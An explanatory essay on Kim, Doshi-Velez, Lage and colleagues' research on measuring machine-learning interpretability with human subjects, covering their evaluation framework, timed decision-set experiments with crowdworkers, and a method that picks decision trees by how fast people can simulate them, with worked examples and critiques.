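# Been Kim, Isaac Lage and Finale Doshi-Velez on testing interpretability with people

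## Why Kim and Doshi-Velez wanted interpretability tested on people

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model makes its predictions. Interest in it grew quickly in the 2010s, as models came into use in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Researchers proposed many kinds of models and explanations as interpretable, often without checking whether anyone could follow them. Between 2017 and 2019, Been Kim, Finale Doshi-Velez, Isaac Lage and their co-authors argued that interpretability should be measured by testing it with people, and began running such tests.

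Kim was then at Google Brain, an AI research group, and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Doshi-Velez is a professor of computer science at Harvard. Lage was her doctoral student there, and Colby College's *Isaac Lage* (2026), a staff profile, lists him as an assistant professor of computer science.

Their joint work has a small prehistory. Kim and Doshi-Velez wrote a paper with Julie Shah in 2015 on selecting interpretable features, and Doshi-Velez, in *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk, compared the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions": reasonable, but too vague to act on until someone turns it into a particular measure. The position paper came in 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, set out what the field should measure and on whom. (Kim's own publication list has it under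 a different title, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.)

The first experiment followed in February 2018, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which Lage did not co-author. It timed people as they checked a suggested output against a set of rules. Later that year, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used people's response times to choose between models that were all accurate enough. In January 2019, the technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the first experiment from one task to three. The same team then published the report's experiments as *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and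 colleagues, 2019) at HCOMP, a conference on crowdsourcing.

The findings belong to the groups that wrote these papers, not to Kim alone. Kim is one of two equal authors on the position paper, but fourth of six on the 2018 experiment, third of five on the NeurIPS paper and fifth of seven on the 2019 papers, whose first four authors share equal credit. Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, is an author on all the experimental papers. The two 2019 papers describe one set of experiments on the same 900 recruits, so the second adds no new evidence to the first.

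### The case against "you'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim begin with two ways researchers at the time justified calling a system interpretable. Some showed that the system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable to some extent. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that both approaches rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

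Kim and Doshi-Velez do not dismiss a researcher's judgment that a model is clear, since the researcher is human and humans are the right test subjects. Their complaint is that this judgment leaves several questions unanswered. Is every model in a supposedly interpretable class equally easy to follow? How does a model with few features compare with one that relies on a few typical examples? Does a doctor at a bedside need the same kind of explanation as a scientist with days to spend? A year earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had argued more harshly that as long as the term has no agreed definition, claims about a model's interpretability "may exhibit a quasi-scientific character".

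Doshi-Velez and Kim define a machine-learning system as interpretable if its workings can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". This leaves a good deal open, and they admit that nobody has a formal definition of explanation. But most of the argument for testing rests on the definition's reference to a human, because a number calculated from the model alone cannot show that a person has understood anything.

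Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which run without human intervention. Either a bad output does little harm, or engineers have studied the problem so well in practice that people trust the system despite its imperfections. They argue that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something that matters, so the system is neither optimised for it nor tested on it.

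Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but nobody can do that for a consideration missing from the formula. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. No engineer can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Scientists who want knowledge from a model cannot write "knowledge" as an objective. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and predictive quality, may also conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

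Lipton retells a case that shows what an explanation can contribute. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them. Test data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. Lage and colleagues note in the HCOMP paper that the researchers found the error by carefully inspecting the model.

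This supports using explanation as one way to reveal such gaps, which is all Doshi-Velez and Kim claim. Where researchers have formalised a criterion, as they have for some kinds of privacy and fairness, they can work on it directly and do not need interpretability.

### Three levels of evaluation

If people want explanations for a purpose, the most direct test is whether the explanations serve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *application-grounded* evaluation, in which real users do the real task. To test a system meant to help doctors diagnose a certain disease, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and look at how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives strong evidence because it tests the system on the task it is meant for. It is also expensive, and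 results for one disease and one tool may not hold for others.

*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay people can take part, which allows larger samples at lower cost. The most important example for the later papers is *simulation*, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and works out what the model will predict. The right answer is whatever the model predicts, even when the model is wrong, so the task measures whether people can follow the model, not whether they agree with it. Kim and Doshi-Velez also list choosing the better of two explanations and saying how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

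*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a computed proxy for interpretability, a quantity calculated from the model alone, and shows that a new method does better on it, for instance by producing a model with fewer features than other methods do.

Such proxies are easy to compute, and an algorithm can optimize them as far as anyone likes. But halving the number of nodes in a decision tree makes it more interpretable only if people find trees with fewer nodes easier to use, and only a test with people can establish that. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore reserve the third level mainly for model classes and penalties that have already passed a test with human subjects. They make exceptions for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Their caution has some basis, since in the NeurIPS paper Lage and colleagues cite a case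 in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

A simplified task is also a stand-in, and a person may be able to work out a model's prediction without being any better at noticing when that prediction is a mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one. Narayanan and colleagues distinguished *intrinsic* tasks, which need only the explanation, from *extrinsic* tasks, such as predicting when a system will go wrong, which also need facts about the world. They chose an intrinsic task because it is easier to control, but conceded that extrinsic tasks are "ultimately what we care about".

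To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method served a task, such as how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical analysis could then extract the few underlying factors that make tasks, or methods, resemble one another. Since every cell would require an experiment in a real application, they suggest guessing at the factors first and testing the guesses on simplified tasks.

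Their guesses about which features of a task matter include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants the reason for one decision or the general pattern. Their guesses about methods include the number and form of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, and whether an explanation defines new units out of old ones. In the crowdworker experiments, which tested some of these guesses, "cognitive chunk" means, more narrowly, an intermediate concept built from several inputs.

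### A three-rule model, worked through

The crowdworker experiments used decision sets, models written as separate if-then rules. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) formally define a decision set as a set of unordered rules, each with one or more conditions and a label. If an input satisfies exactly one rule, the model predicts that rule's label. If it satisfies none, the model predicts a default label, and if it satisfies several, the model uses a tie-breaking function.

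Take an invented model with which a clinic chooses how to remind patients of their appointments:

1. If the patient is over 70 and lives alone, then phone.
2. If the patient missed the last appointment, then phone.
3. If the patient is under 40 and has a mobile number, then text.

The model predicts a letter if no rule applies, and rule 2 takes priority if it applies along with another rule. Suppose the input is a patient who is 34, lives alone, kept the last appointment and has a mobile number. Rule 1 fails on age, although its other condition holds. Rule 2 also fails. Both conditions of rule 3 hold, so the model predicts a text message. Working through these steps to find the prediction is the simulation task. If the same patient had missed the last appointment, rules 2 and 3 would both apply, and the model would predict a phone call because rule 2 takes priority. No rule applies to a 50-year-old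 who kept the last appointment, so the model predicts a letter.

Lipton had called this ability *simulatability* and described it as the strictest sense of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person, given the model and the input, can in a reasonable time step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

A decision tree can express the same policy as a branching sequence of questions. The first question is whether the patient missed the last appointment. If so, the patient gets a phone call. If not, the next question is whether the patient is over 70. For patients over 70, the only remaining question is whether they live alone. For the others, the next question is whether they are under 40 and, if they are, the last is whether there is a mobile number. The whole tree has eleven nodes, made up of five questions and six end points. Yet the 34-year-old's prediction takes only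 four questions, and that of a patient who missed the last appointment takes one. Lipton points out that simulatability may therefore come in two versions, one that depends on the total size of a model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction.

Node count and path length are both computed proxies for interpretability. For decision sets, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the number of rules (three here), the number of conditions in each rule (two, one and two) and the overlap between rules, meaning the cases that satisfy two rules. In the example, rules 2 and 3 overlap, but rules 1 and 3 cannot, because nobody is both over 70 and under 40.

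Lakkaraju and colleagues did test their decision sets on people, comparing them with *decision lists*. The rules in a decision list form a chain of "else if", so a reader has to remember that every earlier rule failed. People answered multiple-choice questions 17% more accurately and 22% faster with decision sets. This is a reason to prefer decision sets to decision lists, but it doesn't show which features of a decision set make it easy or hard to understand.

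### Which complexity to penalise first

The usual way to get a simple model is a regularizer, a penalty that the designer adds during training. In its plainest form the training algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × complexity

where λ sets the price of complexity. Suppose that the clinic's three-rule model is wrong for 10% of patients, and that a version without rule 3 is wrong for 11.5%. With complexity counted in rules and λ at 0.01, the three-rule model scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and the two-rule model 0.115 + 0.02 = 0.135, so the third rule stays. At λ = 0.02 the scores are 0.16 and 0.155, and it goes. The clinic now has a simpler model that makes more mistakes.

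Every penalty carries this risk, so Lage and colleagues want designers to apply only as much as they need. Choosing an interpretable kind of model does not remove the problem. Lipton argues that no linear model, rule system or decision tree is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Extreme cases are easy to compare, since a decision set with 5,000 rules is much harder to simulate than one with five. But Lage and colleagues remark in the technical report that, for trees, it is not clear whether having fewer nodes or shorter paths is more urgent.

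The proxies can also conflict. The clinic could remove the overlap between rules 2 and 3 by adding a condition to rule 3, "and kept the last appointment". No patient's prediction would change, so accuracy would stay the same. The new version would do better under a penalty on overlap but worse under a penalty on rule length. The only way to find out whether receptionists would get through the longer rule faster than the tie-break is to time people using both versions.

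## Timing crowdworkers as they follow rules

Between July and December 2018, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They timed how long participants took to answer questions about decision sets that varied in length, in the number of intermediate concepts and in how often terms repeated. They wanted to learn which kinds of complexity slow people down most, and so which regularizers designers should apply first.

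### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues wrote their rules about fictional aliens because participants might otherwise have relied on what they already knew about food and medicine. In the recipe domain, participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out what each alien likes to eat in various settings, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the clinical domain, the system had worked out which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. The two domains used the same logic and differed only in wording. Since a wrong drug could be fatal and a wrong meal only unpleasant, the comparison tested whether higher stakes change what people find hard. Every question concerned a new alien, to discourage participants from carrying anything over from earlier questions.

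The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble machine-learned ones. Here is a small invented example, modelled on a screen from the earlier experiment by Narayanan and colleagues:

1. If coughing or checking the news, then windy.
2. If windy and weekend, then fruit and grains.
3. If laughing and weekend, then dairy.

Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. In the simulation task, the participant ticks the kinds of food that satisfy the alien, here fruit and grains. In the verification task, the screen also shows a suggested meal, such as apples and rice, and the participant says whether it would satisfy the alien. This meal would, since a dictionary on the screen lists rice as a grain. The counterfactual task adds a change, such as "laughing" in place of "coughing", and the participant says whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. Here it would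 change, because line 3 now applies instead of line 2. The real questions gave three observations about the alien, and the answer depended on all of them.

"Windy" is a cognitive chunk in the experiments' narrower sense. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's broader usage, a single input such as "weekend" would be one too. The example shows an explicit chunk, which has its own name and line. To make it implicit, one would delete line 1 and replace "windy" in line 2 with "coughing or checking the news".

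Each domain had three experiments. The one on size used decision sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output. The researchers lengthened the outputs because people can skim the conditions for words that match the alien, but have to read an output to the end. The experiment on chunks used 1, 3 or 5 of them, either all explicit or all implicit. In the experiment on repetition, the alien's observations appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a set of six lines. Each person took part in only one experiment and answered 18 questions on size or chunks, or 12 on repetition. (The HCOMP paper gives 15 for repetition, but four levels and three tasks make 12.)

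Participants first did a tutorial and three practice questions, one for each task. Anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. Lage and colleagues kept only participants who answered every question in at least one set correctly, and also dropped six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the 900, with between 52 and 70 in each experiment.

### What slowed people down

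For each experiment the researchers fitted a linear regression, which estimates how many seconds each factor adds while the others stay fixed. They used only correct answers, and subtracted each person's average time so that differences between fast and slow readers would not blur the result. For the experiment on size, the equation was

response time − person's average = constant + a × lines + b × output terms + c × verification + d × counterfactual

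where the last two variables are 1 for a question of that type and 0 otherwise, so that c and d give the extra time compared with simulation. The weights for complexity, in seconds, were as follows.

| Change to the decision set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17* | 1.01 |
| One more output term | 2.35* | 1.57 |
| One more chunk | 6.04* | 5.88* |
| Implicit instead of explicit chunks | −13.0* | −7.93* |
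| One more repetition | 1.90 | 0.88 |

Increasing the length from 2 lines to 10 therefore adds about 9 seconds in the clinical domain (8 × 1.17) and 8 in the recipe domain. Going from one chunk to five adds about 24 seconds in both. Lage and colleagues conclude that chunks matter most, then size, and that repetition matters relatively little. They point out that other researchers had concentrated on reducing the overlap between rules, which they equate with reducing repetition. Given these results, designers might do better to focus on length and how a model introduces new concepts.

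The asterisks mark results that remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the factor had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The tables in the 2019 papers contain 66 tests (eleven weights, three measures and two domains), so about three would come out significant by chance if no factor had an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00076. The effect of lines in the recipe domain has a p-value of 0.0032, which is above that threshold, so it is not significant after the correction.

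The text of both 2019 papers contradicts the tables on which domain showed significant effects. Lage and colleagues write that lines and output terms had a significant effect on response time only in the recipe domain, but their tables show the significant results in the clinical domain. At least three other statements reverse the domains in the same way, including one about which domain's participants rated implicit chunks as easier. Either the prose or the column headings must be wrong. The overall pattern holds either way, because every complexity weight for response time has the same sign in both domains.

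Participants took 4 to 16 seconds longer on verification than on simulation, depending on the experiment and domain, and 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions. Lage and colleagues infer that people doing these two tasks simulated the model first and then made the comparison. Participants also got more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions. In the clinical experiment on size, the odds of a correct counterfactual answer were about a quarter of those for simulation, so someone who got 95% of simulation questions right would get about 82% of counterfactual questions right.

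No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think any effect therefore appeared in response time instead. They gave this instruction because people in their pilot studies tended to guess when they had a time limit.

After each answer, participants also rated how hard the decision set was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). These ratings largely followed response time. An extra chunk added 0.18 points in the clinical domain and 0.25 in the recipe domain, and an extra line added 0.05 in both. Lage and colleagues warn against relying on this result to justify simply asking people how hard a model is to use. Participants received $3 however long they took, and took about 19 minutes on average, so they may have disliked the slower decision sets because these lowered their hourly pay.

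### Why a name made people slower

People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the decision set had no names for its chunks. The 2018 experiment had already found the same effect, with differences of 15.3 seconds in the recipe domain and 11.8 in the clinical domain. The researchers had expected explicit chunks to save time. Programmers and mathematicians define terms to avoid rewriting the same expression, and psychologists have long known that grouping helps memory. Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's example of the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

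Lage and colleagues guess that explicit chunks may make a decision set harder to scan, or that people may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. The example shows how both could happen. With an implicit chunk, someone who has just read that the alien is coughing can look for "coughing" and "weekend" and find them together. With an explicit chunk, they find "coughing" in line 1, then have to remember "windy", which is not among the observations, and search the rules again for it. The researchers suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the difference.

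Part of the difference comes from the number of lines, since each explicit chunk adds one. There were three chunks on average, so explicit sets averaged three more lines than implicit ones. At the 2019 rate of about a second per line, the extra lines account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds. At the 2018 rates, they account for about 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds. Narayanan and colleagues noticed this overlap but thought explicit chunks had a larger effect than the added lines alone.

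Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, suggest that the result could come from fluency, the ease with which people process what they read. They don't test this, and they describe the design backwards. They write that people had to read more lines when the description was repeated, but the explicit version had more lines.

A simpler explanation is that the names were useless. CIA, FBI and NSA help because the reader already knows them, but nobody associates coughing or checking the news with "windy". *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with logic programs, which also build concepts out of simpler ones. In one example, a relation called "p1" holds between two people if one is the father or mother of the other. A reader has to work out that "p1" means "parent", and then that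 the whole program defines a grandparent. In the paper's experiments with people, comprehension depended on both a program's complexity and whether it contained such anonymous names.

An experiment on computer code separates the effect of the name from that of the extra line. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, gave 113 people who knew Python six short mathematical functions and had them work out what each one did. Some saw a single long expression, while others saw it broken into steps, with either meaningless names such as "tmp2" or meaningful ones such as "mean" for the intermediate results. For two functions, people seemed to do slightly worse with the meaningless names than with the long expression. The meaningful names made a significant difference only for the hardest function, where they helped. The meaningless names also appeared to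 help with that function, so breaking up an expression can be useful by itself when the expression is difficult enough.

The finding about explicit chunks seems to apply to arbitrary names that a reader has just learned. The researchers used aliens to keep participants' prior knowledge out of the experiment, but that knowledge is what makes a name such as "parent" or "high-risk patient" save time. Each explicit chunk also appeared only twice after its definition, so naming it saved little repetition. Lage and colleagues call for experiments that vary how familiar a concept is and how often the decision set uses it.

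Grouping may help even without a name. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) had 99 people learn to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then classify new ones without an explanation. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same result, such as a flower's habitat being "water or mud", without adding a label like "wet". People who saw grouped details classified more accurately than those who saw the full explanations. Those whose explanations both grouped details and left out irrelevant ones were also faster. The groups were small, with 19 people seeing the full explanations, and the overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). The experiment also didn't compare grouped details with and without a name, so it is only indirect evidence about why people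 were slower when the aliens' chunks had names.

### The 2018 experiment gives a different ranking

In an experiment reported in February 2018, Narayanan and colleagues used the same two domains but only the verification task. They recruited 600 people and kept 452. The decision sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines, between one and five chunks, or between one and five repetitions. Each extra line added 3.77 seconds in the recipe domain and 3.30 in the clinical domain, at least about three times as much as in 2019. Each extra chunk added 8.44 and 4.60 seconds respectively.

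Multiplying each weight by the range that the researchers tested gives the approximate number of seconds between the simplest and the most complex decision sets:

| Change | 2018 clinical | 2018 recipe | 2019 clinical | 2019 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 lines | 26 | 30 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 to 5 output terms | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 to 5 chunks | 18 | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| Fewest to most repetitions | 9 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

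In 2018, adding lines slowed crowdworkers nearly as much as adding chunks in the recipe domain, and more than adding chunks in the clinical domain. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that adding lines increased response time the most. Chunks did not clearly rank first until 2019.

A regularizer meant to save people time would penalize a chunk five or six times as heavily as a line under the 2019 weights, but only one and a half to two times as heavily under the 2018 weights.

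The results for repetition are similar. In 2018 it had a significant effect in the recipe domain, even after correction, and in both domains it added more time over the tested range than longer outputs did. The estimated effect in the clinical domain hardly changed between the experiments, from 2.13 seconds per repetition to 1.90. But the 2019 estimate is so imprecise that, judging by its p-value, the data are compatible with anything from about −1 to 5 seconds. The lack of a significant result in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that designers can ignore repetition.

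Extra lines may have added less time in 2019 than in 2018 for several reasons. The 2019 weights average over three tasks. In the 2019 experiment on size, Lage and colleagues also made each observation appear three times, however long the decision set was, so the extra lines contained no further mentions of the alien's observations. The 2018 paper describes no such control, and its longer sets may have had more relevant lines to check. The participants also differed, since three quarters of recruits passed the practice questions in 2018 and about two fifths did in 2019.

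In the clinical domain of the 2018 experiment, people made more mistakes with longer decision sets but fewer with more chunks, and both effects were significant. Narayanan and colleagues mention the idea that harder material can force people to think more slowly but more carefully. If that happened here, some of the extra time people spent on chunks was useful, and removing the chunks to save time might lead to more mistakes.

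### Whether chunks are really the costliest

The experiments' designs are another reason to doubt the ranking. In both years, the researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer, so that participants could not skim for the relevant one. But participants could skip the rest of a line once they saw that it did not apply to the alien. So the 6 seconds per chunk is the time people took for a necessary step of reasoning, while the 1 second per line is mostly the time they took to pass over something irrelevant. A real model might define twenty concepts and need only one of them for a given patient, and the experiments don't show how much the other nineteen would slow a doctor down.

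The comparison is also between different groups of people. One group saw decision sets of different lengths and another saw different numbers of chunks, with weeks or months between the experiments. Lage and colleagues defend this way of recruiting in a footnote, saying that they make no direct comparisons between experiments. But saying that chunks have a larger effect than lines does compare the experiments, and none of their statistical tests makes that comparison.

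There was also very little variety in the rules. According to the HCOMP paper, the researchers wrote one decision set by hand for each condition and used it for all three tasks, with the words shuffled. The logic was the same in both domains. If the set with five explicit chunks happened to be unusually awkward, it would have been awkward in every task and both domains, and the results would have looked consistent. The very small p-values can't rule this out, because they reflect how reliably people slowed down on these particular decision sets and are only weak evidence about other sets with the same number of chunks.

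Lage and colleagues dropped nearly 60% of their recruits from the results. They think many of these people were rushing to collect their payment, but they add in the HCOMP paper that the tasks were probably hard for lay people because they had designed them for expert users. Some of those they dropped might have learned with more training. The people who remained could already handle logical rules, and about 93% of them lived in the United States or Canada, so complexity may well hinder other people more.

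Lage and colleagues take the agreement between tasks as a sign that future studies could use simulation alone, which is quicker and cheaper. That seems reasonable for measuring how easily people can follow a model. But participants could answer all three kinds of question by simulating the model, so it is not surprising that the same things slowed them down in each task. None of the tasks required anyone to notice that the model was wrong, and the researchers leave it to later work to connect these response times with finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

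## Choosing a model by how fast people can follow it

The crowdworker experiments measured which kinds of complexity slow people down, but designers still had to turn the results into a regularizer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues instead train many sufficiently accurate models, time people on the simulation task with a few of them, and pick the one people follow fastest. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a tree should have fewer nodes or shorter paths.

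### Accuracy up to a threshold, then speed

Lage and colleagues look for the model M that maximizes

p(X|M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor, the *likelihood*, measures how well the model explains the data. The second, the *prior*, expresses how strongly one favours the model before looking at the data. An ordinary regularizer already fits this scheme. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a penalty of λ per rule corresponds to a prior that makes a model less probable by the same factor for each extra rule. That prior is a formula somebody wrote down, whereas Lage and colleagues measure theirs on people.

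Lage and colleagues' likelihood is the same for all models whose accuracy is above a threshold. Below the threshold it falls, slowly at first and then faster. In practice they discarded every model that missed the threshold, and one reviewer of their paper suggested describing only that step and leaving out the probabilities.

The choice of threshold matters. One of their datasets describes 8,000 mushrooms, and the model has to predict which are edible and which are poisonous. Decision trees can classify every mushroom in the validation data correctly, but the researchers set the threshold at 95% accuracy to have a variety of trees to choose from. A tree that misclassifies one mushroom in twenty then counts as much as a perfect one, which would be unsafe if people used the tree to decide which mushrooms to eat.

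For the prior, each input x gets a score:

score(x, M) = maximum time − mean response time, or 0 if the mean exceeds the maximum

The mean is over the people who answered, and p(M) is proportional to the average score over the inputs. Suppose the maximum is 30 seconds and people take 10, 14 and 40 seconds on three inputs. The scores are 20, 16 and 0, so the average is 12. If no input goes over the maximum, the model with the highest average score is the one with the lowest average response time.

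The formula includes only time, not accuracy. Another reviewer asked whether a model that people simulate quickly but incorrectly would count as interpretable, and by this score it would. This risk was limited in the experiments, where people's accuracy was always above 85%.

### Ten tests for 500 trees

For the mushroom data, the researchers trained 500 decision trees with randomly drawn settings, such as a maximum depth between 1 and 7. They did the same with census records on 20,000 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. On the census data, the best trees reached 83% accuracy and the threshold was 80%.

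Timing people on all 500 trees would be impractical, so Lage and colleagues time them on one tree at a time and estimate the rest with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates unmeasured values from a few measured ones by assuming that similar things have similar values. Two trees count as similar if the same features have similar importance in both. The method gives every untested tree a predicted response time and an uncertainty. For a tree that closely resembles one already tested, the prediction is close to the measured time and the uncertainty is small; as the resemblance weakens, the prediction moves toward the general average and the uncertainty grows.

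The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

predicted time − κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much the search favours trees it knows little about. Lage and colleagues found that κ = 1 worked well.

Here is one round with invented numbers. Before any test, the Gaussian process predicts 18 seconds for every tree, with an uncertainty of 4 seconds. People then take 14 seconds on the first tree. For another tree whose similarity to the first is s, from 0 to 1, the predicted time becomes 18 + s × (14 − 18) seconds and the uncertainty becomes 4 × √(1 − s²) seconds, ignoring measurement noise.

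| Untested tree | Similarity | Predicted time | Uncertainty | Predicted time − uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

Tree A has the lowest predicted time, but people test tree B next because its time could plausibly turn out much lower. Suppose they take 11 seconds on it. B is then the fastest tree so far, the predicted times for similar trees fall, and the next round begins.

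The search depends on the measure of similarity, which a reviewer thought might be the wrong kind. The reviewer pointed out that adding many tiny coefficients to a regression model barely changes which features matter, so the two versions count as similar, although one has many more terms for a reader to work through. A small tree and a large one could count as similar for the same reason.

### Neural networks and the missing explanation

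People cannot trace a neural network's calculations in a reasonable time, so Lage and colleagues replace the network with a small decision tree that imitates it near one input. They generate 10,000 artificial inputs close to the real one and record the network's prediction for each. Then they fit trees of increasing depth, up to 10, until one agrees with the network on at least 90% of the points held back for checking. People would do the simulation task with this tree.

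The method needs the network's predictions to vary among nearby inputs. If more than about three quarters of those inputs get the same prediction, the researchers fit no tree and treat the response time as zero, which gives the input the best possible score.

Giving the maximum score to inputs without a local tree can reverse a choice between networks. Suppose the maximum is 30 seconds, and network A has local trees for 40% of inputs, which take people 12 seconds each. Its average score is 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 30 = 25.2. Network B has local trees for only 20% of inputs, and these take people 20 seconds each. Its average score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26, so B scores higher although its explanations take people much longer to use. The score counts having no explanation as perfect interpretability. But someone whose loan application is nowhere near approval may still want to know why, even if one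 could argue that there is little to explain where small changes make no difference to the prediction.

Two of the reviewers were also unconvinced that local trees show whether the network itself is interpretable, since a network could be easy to explain around each input and still be hard to understand as a whole. The experiments with people used only decision trees, so they can't resolve this question. Lage and colleagues tested the extension only in computer simulations, with 250 networks that predict the type of tree cover on a piece of land.

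### Simulations without people

In these simulations, a computed proxy replaced human response time. The four proxies were the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the total number of features the model uses. The researchers could then check what happens when a designer optimizes one proxy but people's speed depends on another.

They took the best model by each proxy and checked how it ranked by the others, and some ranked very badly. So if path length is what slows people down, a designer who minimizes the number of features may end up with a tree that is far from the easiest to follow.

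The next simulation compared estimating the right measure from a few inputs with computing the wrong one precisely. The researchers drew 1,000 samples at each size, up to about 50 inputs, and reported a rank near the worst of the 1,000. Even so, a small sample of the right measure could do better than the wrong measure, though the neural networks needed more inputs than the trees.

This supports testing people on a handful of cases, but less strongly than it seems to. A tree has the same number of nodes and features whichever inputs one picks, so for trees only the two path measures test whether a small sample is enough. The simulated measurements also varied only with the choice of inputs, whereas real people vary from one question to the next. The later human runs used only 8 inputs per tree.

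Finally, Lage and colleagues ran the whole search 100 times for each proxy, with 10 steps per run, and compared it with 1,000 random draws of 10 models. The search did better on all three real datasets and for all four proxies. The best of ten trees drawn at random from 500 ranks about 45th on average, so random choice leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Seven people on census data, nine on mushrooms

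The researchers first hoped to use Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, they paid people $2 to answer 16 questions about one of two trees, and got 33 usable responses for the first tree and 24 for the second. The second tree had longer paths, but the mean response times were almost the same, at 31.62 seconds for the first tree and 30.94 for the second. The standard errors were about 3 and 2.3 seconds, so the pilot could easily have missed a real difference of 5 seconds. Each tree had its own group of people, and the differences between people obscured any difference between trees. A full run of the search with groups this size would have cost around $1,000, and more precise estimates would have cost more.

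They turned instead to machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, 7 for the census data and 9 for the mushroom data. The same people answered questions about every tree in a run, which removed much of the variation. The participants did ten rounds of 8 questions, with one tree per round. The screen, adapted from the first alien experiment, showed a drawing of the tree and the values of the features it used, and people picked the tree's prediction. They then answered questions about two trees chosen by computed proxies, one for its short paths and one for its small number of features.

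Response times fell over the rounds on both datasets, until they were about the same as for the two comparison trees. The search ended with a tree with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and one with few features on the census data. The search had no access to these quantities, so Lage and colleagues suggest that different notions of interpretability matter to users on different datasets.

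The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of participants. They also did only one run on each dataset. Each run tested 10 of the 500 trees, and a different starting point might have led to a different kind of tree.

Practice could explain part of the fall in response times, since people saw the later trees after answering dozens of questions. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person was only about 2 seconds faster at the end, a small change compared with the differences between trees, but one person is weak evidence. The two comparison trees came last, so practice would have helped them most, which slightly strengthens the case for the trees that the search found.

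NeurIPS accepted Lage and colleagues' paper as a spotlight, and the reviewers praised the idea more than the results. One pointed out that no tree chosen by timing people had beaten the trees chosen by a computed proxy, and asked what involving people had achieved. The researchers answered that their work could count as evidence for using these proxies in future. The reviewer replied that it would be more direct and probably easier to give people models that vary in each proxy and see how interpretable they find them. The crowdworker experiments did much the same with rules. The case for putting people inside the search is strongest when nobody knows which proxy to use, and the simulations support that case better than the runs with people do.

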